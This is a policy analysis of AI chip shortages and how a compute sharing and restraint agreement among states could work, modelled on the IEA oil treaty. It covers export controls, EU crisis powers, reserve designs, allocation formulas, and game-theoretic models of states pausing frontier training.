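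CNAS expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2026. Wei said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and the chief executive of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage might continue until 2030. Shares in chip companies fell sharply in the autumn, evidently because investors had become less optimistic about future profits, but buyers could still have been short of chips. Rental prices are a better guide to whether they were, but the reports from late November were contradictory. The shortage had probably eased in parts of the market without ending.

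### Denying a rival and failing an ally

The United States has done more than any other government to control who can buy AI chips. Its rule on H200 sales to China requires exporters to certify that the sales will not take capacity away from the American market. CNAS doubts that any company can credibly promise this, because the H200 needs the same scarce memory, packaging and TSMC capacity as newer chips. Nvidia's switch in March supports that view, because fewer chips for China meant more for American buyers.

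In 2025 the US Senate backed a stricter rule, the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December. In November 2026 the US government began to restrict remote access by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

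These rules are weak evidence of whether the United States would keep a promise to its allies. The 1974 treaty did not oblige members to share oil with their adversaries, and a compute agreement among allies would be very unlikely to include China. Refusing to sell chips to a rival does not break a promise if nobody promised to supply it. It may even help the other members by leaving them more chips to buy.

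The Biden administration's January 2025 caps on AI chip exports are more relevant because they applied to friendly countries. They covered most of the world but exempted eighteen close partners, including Germany and Japan. Poland, a NATO member, was not exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the caps in May, before companies had to comply. Egan thinks the caps still made clear that the United States was willing and able to control other countries' access to compute. She notes that even close allies have since called for AI compute that does not depend on America.

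That same month the Trump administration reached an agreement with the United Arab Emirates that would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirates had been subject to the caps, so a friendly state's access could change within months from a strict limit to a very large allocation, depending on its relations with one administration. The United States broke no sharing agreement in either case, because none existed. But governments that saw both decisions have good reason to want a firmer commitment than a favourable export policy.

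CNAS recommends blocking sales to China while exporting "aggressively" to allies. It reasons that most exported chips go into data centres that American firms build abroad, and that these firms can use the compute to serve customers anywhere or to develop their own models. Such exports help the United States by giving its companies more sites and electricity. The host country gets investment and perhaps faster services, but not necessarily any compute that it can direct in an emergency. If chips became much scarcer, an American government might also extend the H200 condition to allies. Few exports could then meet it, because almost any advanced chip sold abroad would otherwise have gone to an American company.

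Measures against a rival can also hurt an ally by accident. The American restrictions on Wingtech's subsidiaries were aimed at the Chinese company, but they also applied to a Dutch chipmaker and contributed to the crisis that left European carmakers short of chips. The new rule on remote access could likewise affect friendly countries' data centres that serve Chinese customers. A sharing agreement would have to settle in advance whether such measures count as defections.

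### What do existing agreements require?

Governments have set up several arrangements for chip shortages since 2022, but none requires a country to share chips, hold a reserve or restrain demand.

| Arrangement | Share chips? | Hold stocks? | Restrain demand? | What states agree to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Act and its proposed replacement | No | Not states, but the new law could require it of some industries | No | Warn the Commission and coordinate national measures |
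| Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement | No | No | No | Meet in an emergency and help where they can |
| US-EU early-warning arrangement | No | No | No | Exchange information about disruptions |
| Pax Silica | No | No | No | Cooperate on secure supply chains |

The European Union has the strongest emergency powers. Under its 2023 chip law, it can declare a "crisis stage" in a severe shortage. The European Commission proposed a replacement law in June 2026, and EU institutions aim to adopt it by the second quarter of 2027. Both define a crisis in almost the same words, according to *When Chips Run Short* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields. A serious disruption must cause significant shortages that stop essential products from reaching critical sectors, such as health, energy, defence or digital infrastructure, and seriously harm how those sectors work.

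The European Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" of a crisis, but there is no numerical threshold like the 7 percent in the oil treaty. A qualified majority of member governments must then vote to declare the crisis. In the IEA, once the staff make a finding, the measures take effect unless a large majority votes to stop them. A few reluctant governments could therefore delay the European system much more easily.

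Once a crisis stage is in force, the Commission can demand information from any company in the chip supply chain and fine it up to €300,000 for a false or late answer. It can also issue priority-rated orders, which oblige a chipmaker to serve a critical sector before its other customers, at a fair price. The company is not liable for contracts it breaks to comply, but if it refuses, it can face a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day. These orders bind only companies that have a special status under the law or that accepted the duty in return for public money. The Commission can also buy chips jointly for the member states that want to take part. Governments used a similar scheme for vaccines in the pandemic to avoid bidding against one another.

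Nearly all of these duties fall on companies. Member states must warn the Commission of serious risks and coordinate their national measures, but no state has to give up chips because another has lost more. The EU's treaties generally forbid members to restrict exports to one another, with exceptions such as public security. That should discourage hoarding within the Union, but it gives nobody a right to a particular share. Under the new proposal, the Commission could also order certain industries to stockpile chips if they had ignored its earlier recommendations, which would be the closest thing to the oil treaty's emergency reserve.

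The powers would be of little use in a shortage of AI chips. Freshfields thinks a severe disruption at the dominant maker of advanced chips could arguably meet the crisis test. But the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for these chips, so the Commission would have hardly any producer to send a priority order to. The Commission hopes that a first European plant for them might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. A priority order to Nexperia's German factory would not have solved the Nexperia problem either, because most of the company's chips still had to pass through Dongguan.

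The proposal also covers competition with other governments, including friendly ones. If a foreign government gives a European chipmaker a priority order, the company must inform the Commission, which may require it to put European orders first if critical sectors would suffer. A company must also give the Commission any information about its chip business that a foreign government requests. The United States made such a request in 2021. Two allies could therefore issue conflicting orders to the same factory, and no agreement between them determines which order would prevail.

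Lotito (2026), in a review for the European Parliament, counts the crisis mechanism among the 2023 law's main achievements. But the Commission concedes that "significant gaps remain" in the Union's ability to deal with shortages. It held a first simulation with member states in 2025 and plans a crisis manual by mid-2027. Like the IEA's tests of oil sharing, a simulation cannot show whether governments would carry out unpopular measures.

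Agreements between the EU, the United States and Asian countries require less of their members. The Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement, in force since February 2024, joins the United States with Japan, South Korea, India and others. A member facing a disruption can use the agreement's Crisis Response Network to call an emergency meeting and ask for help, such as finding other suppliers. The other members help as far as they are able and their laws allow. Taiwan, whose government has the most influence over the supply of AI chips, is not a member.

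The United States and the EU agreed in December 2022 to warn each other of disruptions in the chip supply chain. Prompt warnings can prevent some of the panic that drove double-booking. But they can also give a government time to buy before its partners do, because the agreement doesn't commit either side to hold back.

Pax Silica, an American-led coalition formed in December 2025, covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips, and its founding declaration sets out shared aims. CNAS wants the coalition to coordinate investment so that each country builds on what it already does well and no single failure can stop the supply. Such planning could make shortages rarer in the 2030s, but members would still have no rule for dividing chips if a shortage came sooner.

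## What would a sharing and restraint agreement for compute contain?

Nobody appears to have published a full design for an agreement to divide AI chips or computing time among states in a shortage. Several proposals cover parts of one, and the most detailed is about minerals.

### Who has proposed something similar?

*Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, an article in the American online law and security journal Just Security, comes closest in spirit to such an agreement. It warns that a foreign government or company could withhold the AI that a country needs for its hospitals, banks and power grids. Citing the IEA as a model, it calls for agreements among like-minded states that guarantee access to AI, and acknowledges that these "do not yet exist". It does not specify how large a shortage would trigger sharing or how much each member would give.

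The article is more specific about hosting, in which a country could place some of its computing abroad under a contract that guarantees continuity and access. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework that includes a one-gigawatt data centre in France for the Emirates.

*Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) also compares chips with oil. It recommends international bodies to oversee access to the raw materials for chips, but its main recommendations include neither a chip reserve nor a duty to share. A state that makes no chips would gain little from a right to raw materials. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members could deny advanced chips to countries that host unregulated AI development. That is closer to an embargo than to sharing, though Belfield also wants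 the United States, its allies and AI companies to invest jointly in very large computing clusters.

Other proposals would give a single country a reserve. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a strategic reserve of the raw materials needed to make AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then argued for a "strategic national reserve of computing power", Malay Mail (2025) reported. He said it should benefit the government, not private companies, according to PC Gamer.

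In a May 2026 letter to the leaders of Congress, OpenAI's head of global affairs compared "strategic compute" with the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve (Lehane 2026). He meant working data centres, with chips, power and staff, that would be "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". OpenAI has a commercial interest in such a reserve because the government would use it to run frontier models like OpenAI's. Lehane mentions supporting allies but does not offer them any of the capacity.

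The US government planned a computing reserve before the AI boom. The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) drew on a 2020 consortium that had provided supercomputing for COVID-19 research. According to OODA Loop, companies, universities and government agencies would supply computing and expertise in a national emergency, such as a pandemic, an earthquake or a chemical spill. NITRD, the government's programme for coordinating computing research, describes a pilot office whose goals include preparing resources and approving access rules in advance. Officials rehearsed two crises in August 2024, partly to learn what might keep federal agencies from taking part (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*). The plan is for crises that computing could help to solve, not a shortage of computing, but the same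 preparations would be useful in both.

A third group of proposals aims to help poorer countries get compute in ordinary times. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, combines the demand of many countries to negotiate lower prices. ITS Rio's *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from a Brazilian research institute, proposes doing the same for compute. Governments, companies and foundations would pay into a fund, which could also issue bonds backed by their pledges. Countries would pay a growing share of the cost as they became richer. At a 2025 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), the institute's director said that Gavi has separate groups to manage the money, decide what to buy and decide who gets it. An emergency agreement could divide its work in a similar way, but the draft contains no emergency trigger and no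 duty to cut consumption.

ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) suggests that the G7 pool compute, talent and data to develop advanced AI. This is also a plan to build capacity together, and it has no rule for a shortage.

### The plans for minerals

The IEA has begun to apply its experience with oil to critical minerals such as lithium, gallium and rare earths. It held an exercise on a rare earth shortage in November 2025. In January 2026 it suggested that countries coordinate when they buy and release mineral stocks, store some of them together, and set aside production capacity for emergencies. In February ministers backed expanding the minerals programme, but participation is voluntary, according to their declaration (IEA, 2026).

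*Collective security in a fragmented world* (Miller and Morandi, 2026) proposes binding rules for stocks of priority minerals. Each member would hold a minimum stock of every priority mineral, measured in days of net imports, and commit part of it to an international reserve. Members would release stocks after a supply loss of more than 7 percent, a major geopolitical shock or an extreme price movement. The IEA would run the system and collect data at least quarterly. China would be welcome to share data but would not be bound by the rules, because Miller and Morandi see no reason for it to accept limits on its own market power. Most of the released minerals would go to buyers through auctions and market sales, so the plan resembles the IEA's coordinated stock releases more than its sharing system.

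| Proposal | Reserve | Emergency trigger | Sharing between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security | No | No | Guaranteed access, without a formula |
| OpenAI's strategic compute | National | No | No |
| US computing reserve | National | National emergencies | No |
| Gavi-style alliance | No | No | Yes, but for ordinary times |
| Miller and Morandi (minerals) | National, partly committed to the group | 7 percent loss, geopolitical shock or price jump | Joint releases, mostly through the market |

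### What could a state hold in reserve?

A compute agreement could count three things as reserves: finished chips in storage, stocks of components and materials, and working capacity that a government can reassign at short notice.

Stored chips are easy to count, but they age and earn nothing, and members would have to keep powered buildings ready for chips they might never install. Members could also cause a shortage by buying them. Miller and Morandi calculate that if seven large economies each built up 180 days of cobalt imports, they would need up to 34 percent of a year's world supply. If members stored 90 days of chip deliveries in one year, they would take 25 percent of their new chips out of use. Spreading the purchases over five years would reduce this to 5 percent a year.

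Materials are much cheaper to store than chips. The IEA estimates that its members could hold six months of the gallium they import from their largest supplier for about $800,000 in operating costs. For rare earth magnets, the figure is almost $90 million. But these stocks help only when chip factories are running and short of the stored material. The agency advises countries to store minerals in the form they import and can use at home. By the same logic, a state without chip factories would store finished chips. It could pay to store materials in Taiwan or South Korea, but a blockade might trap the materials, or the chips made from them, there. No one can store packaging capacity, one of the scarcest inputs in the 2026 shortage.

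The remaining option is to reserve working capacity. Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that countries cannot stockpile inference, the running of finished AI models, as they can stockpile oil. But they can reserve the machines. A government could pay a data-centre owner a yearly fee for the right to interrupt less urgent work in an emergency. Until then, the owner would keep earning money from the machines and would replace them as they aged.

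This could cost much less than keeping a data centre idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate, leaving it idle for a year would cost about $2.4 billion in lost revenue. Taking it over for three months would cost about $600 million plus the yearly fee, and the government would pay the $600 million only in an emergency.

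The main drawback is that reassigning a machine adds no compute, because another user loses what the priority user gains. Governments might also exaggerate such reserves, as they did when they counted oil that refineries needed to keep running. For example, a data centre that already serves hospitals and banks should not count as a reserve for them. Members should count only machines whose current work can stop, and should test this by moving some work. Miller and Morandi propose something similar for minerals, a "live" stock that governments regularly sell from and refill. They also warn that rights to draw on another country's stocks may be hard to obtain when markets are tight. Governments would therefore need to buy rights over foreign data centres well before a shortage.

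### What would members give up?

The simplest form of restraint is an equal percentage cut in new chips. If the cut is 10 percent, a state that expected 70 units accepts 63. Officials could check this against delivery records, which is easier than proving that drivers have saved petrol. But an equal cut could do more harm in one country than in another, for example if it delayed a hospital's new system rather than an advertising company's.

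Governments could require data centres to serve essential users first. Most hospitals could continue with existing chips, but they would need protection from a provider that raised prices, moved capacity to better-paying customers or closed their accounts. Agreeing on a list of essential users would be difficult, because every ministry would want its own sector on it. A priority rule also would not save compute unless governments decided whose work should stop.

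A limit on frontier training would free large groups of modern, closely connected chips and affect only a few companies. Ordinary users would hardly notice at first. However, members would have to define a frontier training run, and a company might evade the limit by splitting a run into smaller ones or calling it research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals for similar limits in arms-control style agreements, including a "Global Compute Pause Button" with caps on training and a register of chips. It finds that these proposals depend on technology not yet ready for this purpose, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a company has trained. For now, inspectors would have to rely mostly on company records.

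A training limit would also place most of the burden on the United States, while Chinese developers outside the agreement could continue training. Members would probably accept a limit only for a short time and after other measures had failed. A workable agreement might use equal cuts to divide chips among states, leave each government to protect essential users at home, and reserve training limits for a severe shortage.

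### When would the agreement apply?

The trigger should compare chip deliveries with what chipmakers had confirmed, not with what buyers wanted. At the 2025 panel, OpenAI's representative said that unequal access was only part of the problem because "everyone needs more". If unmet demand counted as a shortage, the emergency might never end. The agreement's staff could fix the baseline at the deliveries chipmakers had confirmed before the disruption, as the oil treaty does with past consumption.

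A threshold of 7 percent may be too low for chips. A technical problem with one new chip model could delay 7 percent of deliveries for a month or two without creating an emergency. Members could choose a higher figure or require the loss to last for a full quarter. Prices would be a poor trigger because different measures of chip rental prices often differ.

A selective trigger would matter more than it did for oil, because export controls can cut off one state while the others receive everything they ordered. The agreement would also need a separate rule for computing that a state rents abroad, because the oil treaty's timetable of about 23 days would be fast enough for chips that take months to make but far too slow for a hospital that will lose its cloud account within a day. Members could promise to keep existing services running while they examine a dispute.

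### How would members divide the chips?

Suppose states X, Y and Z import all their chips and expect 70, 20 and 10 units of new computing power a year. Each has a reserve equal to 90 days of expected deliveries. A disruption then cuts the group's supply from 100 units a year to 60.

| Units a year | X | Y | Z | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deliveries | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted after 10 percent restraint | 63 | 18 | 9 | 90 |
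| Reserve draw | 21 | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| Supply right | 42 | 12 | 6 | 60 |
| Deliveries before sharing | 55 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| Gives up (−) or receives (+) | −13 | +9 | +4 | 0 |

As in the oil formula, the states use their reserves to cover the 30 units still missing after the cut, which leaves X, Y and Z with supply rights of 42, 12 and 6 units. If X's companies have better contracts and have taken 55 units, X must give up 13, with 9 going to Y and 4 to Z.

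Each supply right is exactly 60 percent of the deliveries the state expected, because all three reserves are proportional to expected deliveries. The formula therefore gives the same result as dividing the available chips in proportion to normal purchases, much as the oil companies did with oil in 1973-74.

Members can gain under this rule by exaggerating their forecasts. If X had claimed to expect 90 units instead of 70, its supply right would have risen to 45, leaving less for Y and Z. But its required reserve would also have risen, from about 17 units to 22. Using the same forecast for both calculations would therefore give members a reason not to exaggerate, provided that they really had to hold the reserves.

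The formula also preserves existing inequality. X gets 70 percent of the chips during the shortage because it bought 70 percent before. A state that could never afford AI chips would get none. Brazil, for example, has only about 0.2 percent of the world's computing power, according to figures cited at the 2025 panel. Members could set aside a few units for countries in this position, but they would then be running a development programme as well as an insurance scheme.

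### Deliveries or remote access?

X could meet its obligation by giving up places in the production queue. Chipmakers would send the next 13 units to Y and Z, which would own them permanently. This works only if Y and Z have buildings and power ready. They might also wait months for the chips.

X could also lend Y and Z 13 units of its installed capacity over the internet. They could start work within days, but X could withdraw the access later. X could reduce both problems by combining the methods, lending capacity at once and ending the loan only after the redirected chips were running in Y and Z.

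A guarantee of remote access would have to specify the type of chip, the number of hours, the price, data protection and the conditions for ending the loan. European governments have some experience with such terms. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union body, pools publicly owned supercomputers across member states and, since a 2024 amendment, has offered capacity for AI training to European users, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) describes a quantum computer that EuroHPC owns outright, although its partners in the project control half of the computing time. States can therefore accept fixed rights to a machine that they do not own. But EuroHPC's shares do not change when one country suddenly runs short, whereas shares under a sharing agreement would.

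Many users would need only access to a finished model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a rule requiring states to share access to leading models, perhaps at a market price. A donor might prefer this to lending chips because the donor could more easily prevent the recipient from training a competing model. The recipient would then depend on the donor for the model as well as the machines.

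The recipient would presumably pay the market price, as under the oil treaty, but members would first need a market they trusted. MeriTalk reports that a US government plan for AI calls for spot and forward markets in compute, because buyers of large amounts must often sign long-term contracts. If such markets developed, governments could auction time on their reserved machines, much as IEA members sell oil from their stocks. An auction would be simpler than allocation, but the state that had lost the most could be outbid.

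### Who would run the system?

A neutral secretariat would have to collect the data, decide when the trigger applied, calculate supply rights and track loans. If the US government did this work, other members might doubt its figures, since US companies would often have to give up chips.

Miller and Morandi compare nine international institutions as hosts for a minerals system. They rate the IEA highest but regard its limited membership as a weakness. For compute, the IEA has experience with emergencies, while the OECD has done more work on AI policy. Taiwan belongs to neither, but it is a member of the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, which is a precedent for including it.

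Companies would have to do most of the practical work. Chip designers and manufacturers would report their delivery schedules and redirect orders. Cloud companies would serve essential users first and honour guarantees of remote access. As with oil, the staff could first ask companies for voluntary offers, and governments could compel them to act if the offers fell short. The companies would want protection from antitrust suits and from claims by customers whose orders they delayed.

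The oil system relied on about forty companies. A compute agreement could start with fewer, because five American firms own most of the world's AI compute and a few companies design and make the chips. This would simplify the work but make the system depend heavily on American law. If Congress did not give the companies the necessary legal protection, the secretariat could do little.

### What would have to be measured?

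| Quantity | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deliveries | Orders confirmed by chipmakers | Buyers exaggerate, and plans change |
| Actual deliveries | Sales and customs records | Smuggling and resale |
| Reserves | Contracts and regular tests | Two governments may count the same machine |
| Remote access | Cloud companies' billing records | The customer may not be the final user |
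| Frontier training | Company records and inspections | It can look like other work |

Members would first need a common unit for measuring compute. Because no single measure suits every kind of AI work, they could keep separate accounts for training and inference, though this would lead to more disputes. When a company from one member country owns a data centre in another, it may be best to count the capacity toward whichever country has a guaranteed right to use the machines in an emergency.

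The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found a few years ago that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. Research groups have since published estimates, but an error of 20 percent could misclassify a state that should receive chips as one that should give them up.

Company data would be harder to keep confidential for AI chips than for minerals. Miller and Morandi suggest that governments combine company figures into national totals before submitting them. In a small country, one company may own nearly all the AI chips, so the national total would reveal its holdings. Companies could instead report directly and in confidence to the secretariat, as oil companies do to the IEA. The staff could then compare the shipments chipmakers reported with the arrivals governments reported.

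Limits on training would be the hardest part to administer. Dividing new deliveries would be the easiest, because chipmakers already know what they have sold and to whom.

### What if the shortage lasts for years?

In the example, the three states draw 30 units a year from reserves that total about 25, so the reserves last ten months. Under the oil treaty's rules, governments would have to consider further measures when half was gone, after five months. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build. To draw at the same rate for three years, members would need reserves of 90 units, or about 330 days of expected deliveries.

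The machines that make up the reserved working capacity would still be there after ten months, but the gap would keep growing. After one year the group would have received 30 units fewer than the restraint rule allowed, and the reserve could make up 25 of them. After three years the gap would be 90 units, and the same reserve would cover only 28 percent of it, even if no machines had worn out.

The baseline would also go out of date. By the third year, the expected deliveries would still reflect plans made before the crisis. A state that had built new data centres since then would have no claim to chips for them, while a state that had abandoned its plans would keep its share. Members could update the figures each year, but they would then be bargaining over shares during a shortage, which the formula was supposed to prevent.

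Loans and training limits would become harder to bear too. If X kept taking 55 of the 60 units each year and met its obligation only by lending, it would have to lend 13 units of capacity after the first year, 26 after the second and 39 after the third. A developer that postpones a training run for six months may catch up, but one that postpones it for three years would probably lose its place at the frontier.

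Miller and Martínez (2025) reach a similar conclusion about minerals in *Critical stocks, critical stakes*, finding that stockpiles can help with sudden disruptions but do little about chronic undersupply. They note that a mineral shortage, like a shortage of AI chips, mainly slows growth, since existing solar panels and wind turbines keep working.

A compute agreement could therefore have different rules for the first year and for later years. Members would at first use reserves, loans and training limits. If the shortage continued, they would divide new chips proportionally and guarantee access for essential services. They would also need to increase supply together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that democracies speed up approval of one another's AI investments and coordinate industrial policy where the supply chain depends on countries outside the group. In the example, members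 would have to start expanding supply well before the crisis, because a factory begun on the first day of the crisis would open at least fourteen months after the reserves ran out.

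## Would chip-consuming states keep such an agreement?

A rule for dividing chips is useful only if governments follow it when their own companies are short. Their reasons for following it depend on what they promise and to whom. Allies could promise to share supply and jointly restrain their use, as members of the oil treaty did. Rivals such as the United States and China could also promise each other to limit frontier training. The oil treaty had no equivalent because its members were allies and neutral states.

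### Would allies share chips?

The member that buys the most chips gains the least from insurance. Suppose members divide the remaining supply in proportion to their normal purchases, as states X, Y and Z did in the earlier example. Each member's share of any loss then equals its share of the group's normal purchases. X buys 70 percent of the group's chips, so if only X's deliveries fail, X still bears 70 percent of the loss and the others cover 30 percent. Z buys 10 percent, so the others would cover 90 percent of a loss that hit only Z.

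Even if every country except China joined, the United States would have about four-fifths of the group's compute, so the others could cover only a fifth of an American loss. The arrangement might still be fair if all members ran the same risk of losing supply, but American companies have better contracts than most buyers, and their government controls exports of the main chip designs. The United States would therefore probably give more than it received.

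In a letter that Keohane quotes in *The demand for international regimes* (1982), the political scientist Robert Jervis suggested that even a disaster affecting everyone could give states a reason to insure one another. They might fear that some would suffer less and come out stronger, so they could agree to keep their relative positions unchanged. Keohane doubted that the states that gained on the others would compensate them. In the earlier example, where X's companies had taken 55 of the 60 available units, X would have to give up chips that were putting it further ahead.

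Keohane also observes that large states have more reason than small ones to provide benefits that everyone shares. This helps explain why the United States sells so much oil in coordinated releases, since it uses a lot of it and gains from the lower price. It would have less of this incentive to share chips, because a chip that goes to a Dutch hospital does little for American users.

Mutual dependence is a better reason for the United States to comply, because it needs Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines to get advanced AI chips. Every AI chip contains memory, so a South Korean export ban could hurt American buyers fairly soon. A Dutch refusal to sell new machines would mainly delay factories opening years later. Either measure would reduce supply for everyone, so these partners would probably use it only after a serious breach. China's export block on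 Nexperia's chips shows that withholding a cheap component can quickly bring governments to negotiate, but it does not show that allies would do this to one another.

The main donor can withdraw remote access, which gives smaller members a strong reason to keep the agreement. A member that resold chips to China, for example, could lose its borrowed computing time within a day. But the arrangement gives smaller members no comparable leverage over the main donor.

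Chip access could also become part of a wider security relationship. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank, compares the power to allocate hundreds of thousands of advanced chips with military basing rights. On this view, the United States could lose an ally's cooperation on other matters if it broke a promise to that ally. But a government that uses chips as a bargaining tool also has a reason to reject a sharing formula, because it could no longer choose who gets them.

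Leicht also warns that a country hosting many American chips could change sides in a conflict between the United States and China. An American government that feared this would rather lend computing time on machines in the United States, but it would still have to justify the loan to American companies short of chips. The American rule that H200 sales to China must not reduce domestic supply suggests that the government would put domestic buyers first, although that rule was made for a rival.

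A loan of about 1 percent of American compute, limited to essential services abroad, would probably survive these pressures, because the United States would give up little and could end the loan. A duty to hand over scarce new chips for several years would be much harder to keep.

### Do allies mind falling behind one another?

Political scientists distinguish absolute gains, which leave a state better off than before, from relative gains, which leave it better off compared with others. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defends the realist view that states must look after their own security and therefore find cooperation harder than Keohane and others suggest. A state may refuse an agreement that benefits it if its partner would benefit more. Keohane allows for this when governments want things such as high status, which one state can have only if others have less.

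Snidal (1991) argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that a state's concern about its partner gaining more is a serious obstacle to cooperation when only two states compete, but matters much less when there are more. Suppose a deal gives one state 2 units of compute and its partner 3. If they are the only two rivals, the first state falls behind by 1 unit. If there are five rivals and only these two make the deal, the first state still falls 1 unit behind its partner but gains 2 on each of the other three. If it refused, it would give up that gain, and its partner could offer the deal to one of the other three.

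Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, instead of treating it as a fixed preference. A state has good reason to worry about its partner's advantage if the partner could use it to attack or coerce the state. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the issue directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains.

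Powell's approach suggests that relative gains in compute should matter less among allies than between the United States and China. The Netherlands has little reason to fear that South Korea will use additional AI chips against it. Allies do compete for AI companies and investment, and the United States may want to keep its commercial lead over Europe. But if allies compare themselves mainly with China, sharing can improve their position by keeping a partner's economy and armed forces supplied with chips. This argument is so far only an inference from theory.

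### Would allies hold back together?

An AI company can avoid a limit on computing by moving its work to a data centre abroad, an option drivers don't have when a speed limit is imposed to save petrol. If members restricted only the machines on their own territory, their reported use might fall while their companies rented replacement capacity elsewhere. The limit would therefore have to apply to companies wherever they operate. Since American firms own most of the world's AI compute, other members would depend heavily on the United States to enforce it.

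Chip use is easier to check than petrol consumption because only a few firms own the chips, and officials could compare those firms' billing records with chipmakers' deliveries. This is good evidence that officials could enforce a limit today, but not that they could once many more firms owned chips.

Members would also be tempted to buy extra chips before or during a shortage. In the oil-hoarding example, extra stocks were expensive, so some governments would hold back as long as they expected others to. Extra AI chips, however, can earn money while their owner waits for an emergency. At October 2026 rents, an H100 in constant use would earn back its release price in about 17 months, before running costs. A government that encouraged its companies to buy early might therefore get both security and a profit.

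Members could reduce this temptation by dividing new chips according to orders confirmed before the shortage. They would still have to detect purchases through subsidiaries and foreign cloud companies.

### When is trust enough between rivals?

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to hold back from frontier training, with invented payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 10, because they avoid dangerous accidents and use their chips for other work. If both train, each gets 4. If only one trains, it gets 7, because it gains better models but still bears much of the danger, and the other gets 1.

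| Gain for one state | The rival holds back | The rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 1 |
| It trains, and being ahead brings no extra prize | 7 | 4 |
| It trains, and being ahead is worth another 5 | 12 | 4 |

Without the prize, this is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, and a state that trusts its rival to hold back from training will hold back too. If the prize is larger than 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each state then does better by training, whatever its rival does, so trust is no longer enough to make it hold back.

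Even without a prize, a concern for relative gains can lead a state to break the agreement. A state that trains alone ends up 6 points ahead of its rival. If it values each point of that lead at more than half a point of its own gain, it will break the agreement.

A stag hunt is easier for negotiators to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt.

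*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would be so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that this is only one possibility. They model a leader and a follower that can each pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they consider it less bad, they may pause only if they trust each other, as in a trust dilemma, the leader may pause while the follower races, or both may race. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, and near-equal states are the most tempted to race.

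Roussel and colleagues cite public warnings and opinion polls as evidence that people are becoming more worried about AI. This supports their claim that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising, but it does not show how governments weigh that harm against a lead in AI. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

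If governments see little danger in racing to develop AI, they may not prefer mutual restraint at all. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop AI unsafely get 68 points each if no disaster occurs, compared with 59 for two who always develop it safely. Mutual caution gives a higher expected score only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent. Below that level, both players prefer to race even if they trust each other completely. The experiment also found that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely. This suggests that a state losing ground would be the hardest to restrain, although a game cannot reproduce the stakes a government faces.

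Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two profit-seeking firms. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race, and when it is high, they slow down out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so each firm's expectations of the other matter. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

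### Would inspectors catch a cheat in time?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading state and a follower six months behind. Each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and isn't stopped, it gets 3.2, while the state that keeps waiting gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause needs inspections.

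In this model, a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret advance in time is enough to deter one. A state that gets caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one that doesn't gets 3.2, so cheating is worth on average 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so governments that feared even a single success would need much better inspections than deterrence requires.

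Gan says that no evidence guides the values used. In the example, controlling the outcome is assumed to be worth four times as much as everything else a country gains from surviving. If control were worth only twice as much and nothing else in the formula changed, successful cheating and mutual compliance would both be worth 1.6, so a country would gain nothing by cheating. Whether a pause needs inspections therefore depends on how much countries value control, which nobody has measured.

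The time to respond also shrinks during a pause, because both sides keep adding chips. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six if it began two years later. In Gan's main example, sufficient monitoring becomes too expensive for the two states after about 19 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the pause would not be worth its monitoring cost even at the start.

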